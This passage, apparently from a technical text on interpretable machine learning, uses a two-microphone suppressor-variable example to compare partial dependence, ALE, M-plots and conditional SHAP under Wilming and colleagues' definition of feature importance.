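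In their model the signal $Y$ is $-1$ or 1 with equal probability, and

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2,$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are normal noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier uses the sign of

$$f(x) = \alpha\Big(x_1 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive scaling factor. The PD of $f$ for the second feature is the line $-\alpha c\,(s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, which is flat only if the noises are uncorrelated. The ALE has the same slope because $f$ is additive. The M-plot is zero everywhere: given $x_2$, the expected value of $X_1$ is $(c\,s_1/s_2)\,x_2$, and the two terms cancel.

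Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. The M-plot meets this criterion, but the PD does not. Conditional SHAP values use the same averages as the M-plot but also fail, because they include the nonzero change from adding $x_2$ when the classifier already has $x_1$.

However, the result depends on the definition used. The classifier uses the second feature, and its PD correctly shows this. In the example with unused body mass index, the PD and the ALE are flat but the M-plot is not. Missing data cannot explain the disagreement, because for any $c$ strictly between $-1$ and 1 every combination of the two features can occur, and all the curves are identified. An engineer can use the PD or the ALE to check whether the classifier relies on the second microphone, and the M-plot to check whether that microphone's recording alone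 is informative about the signal.
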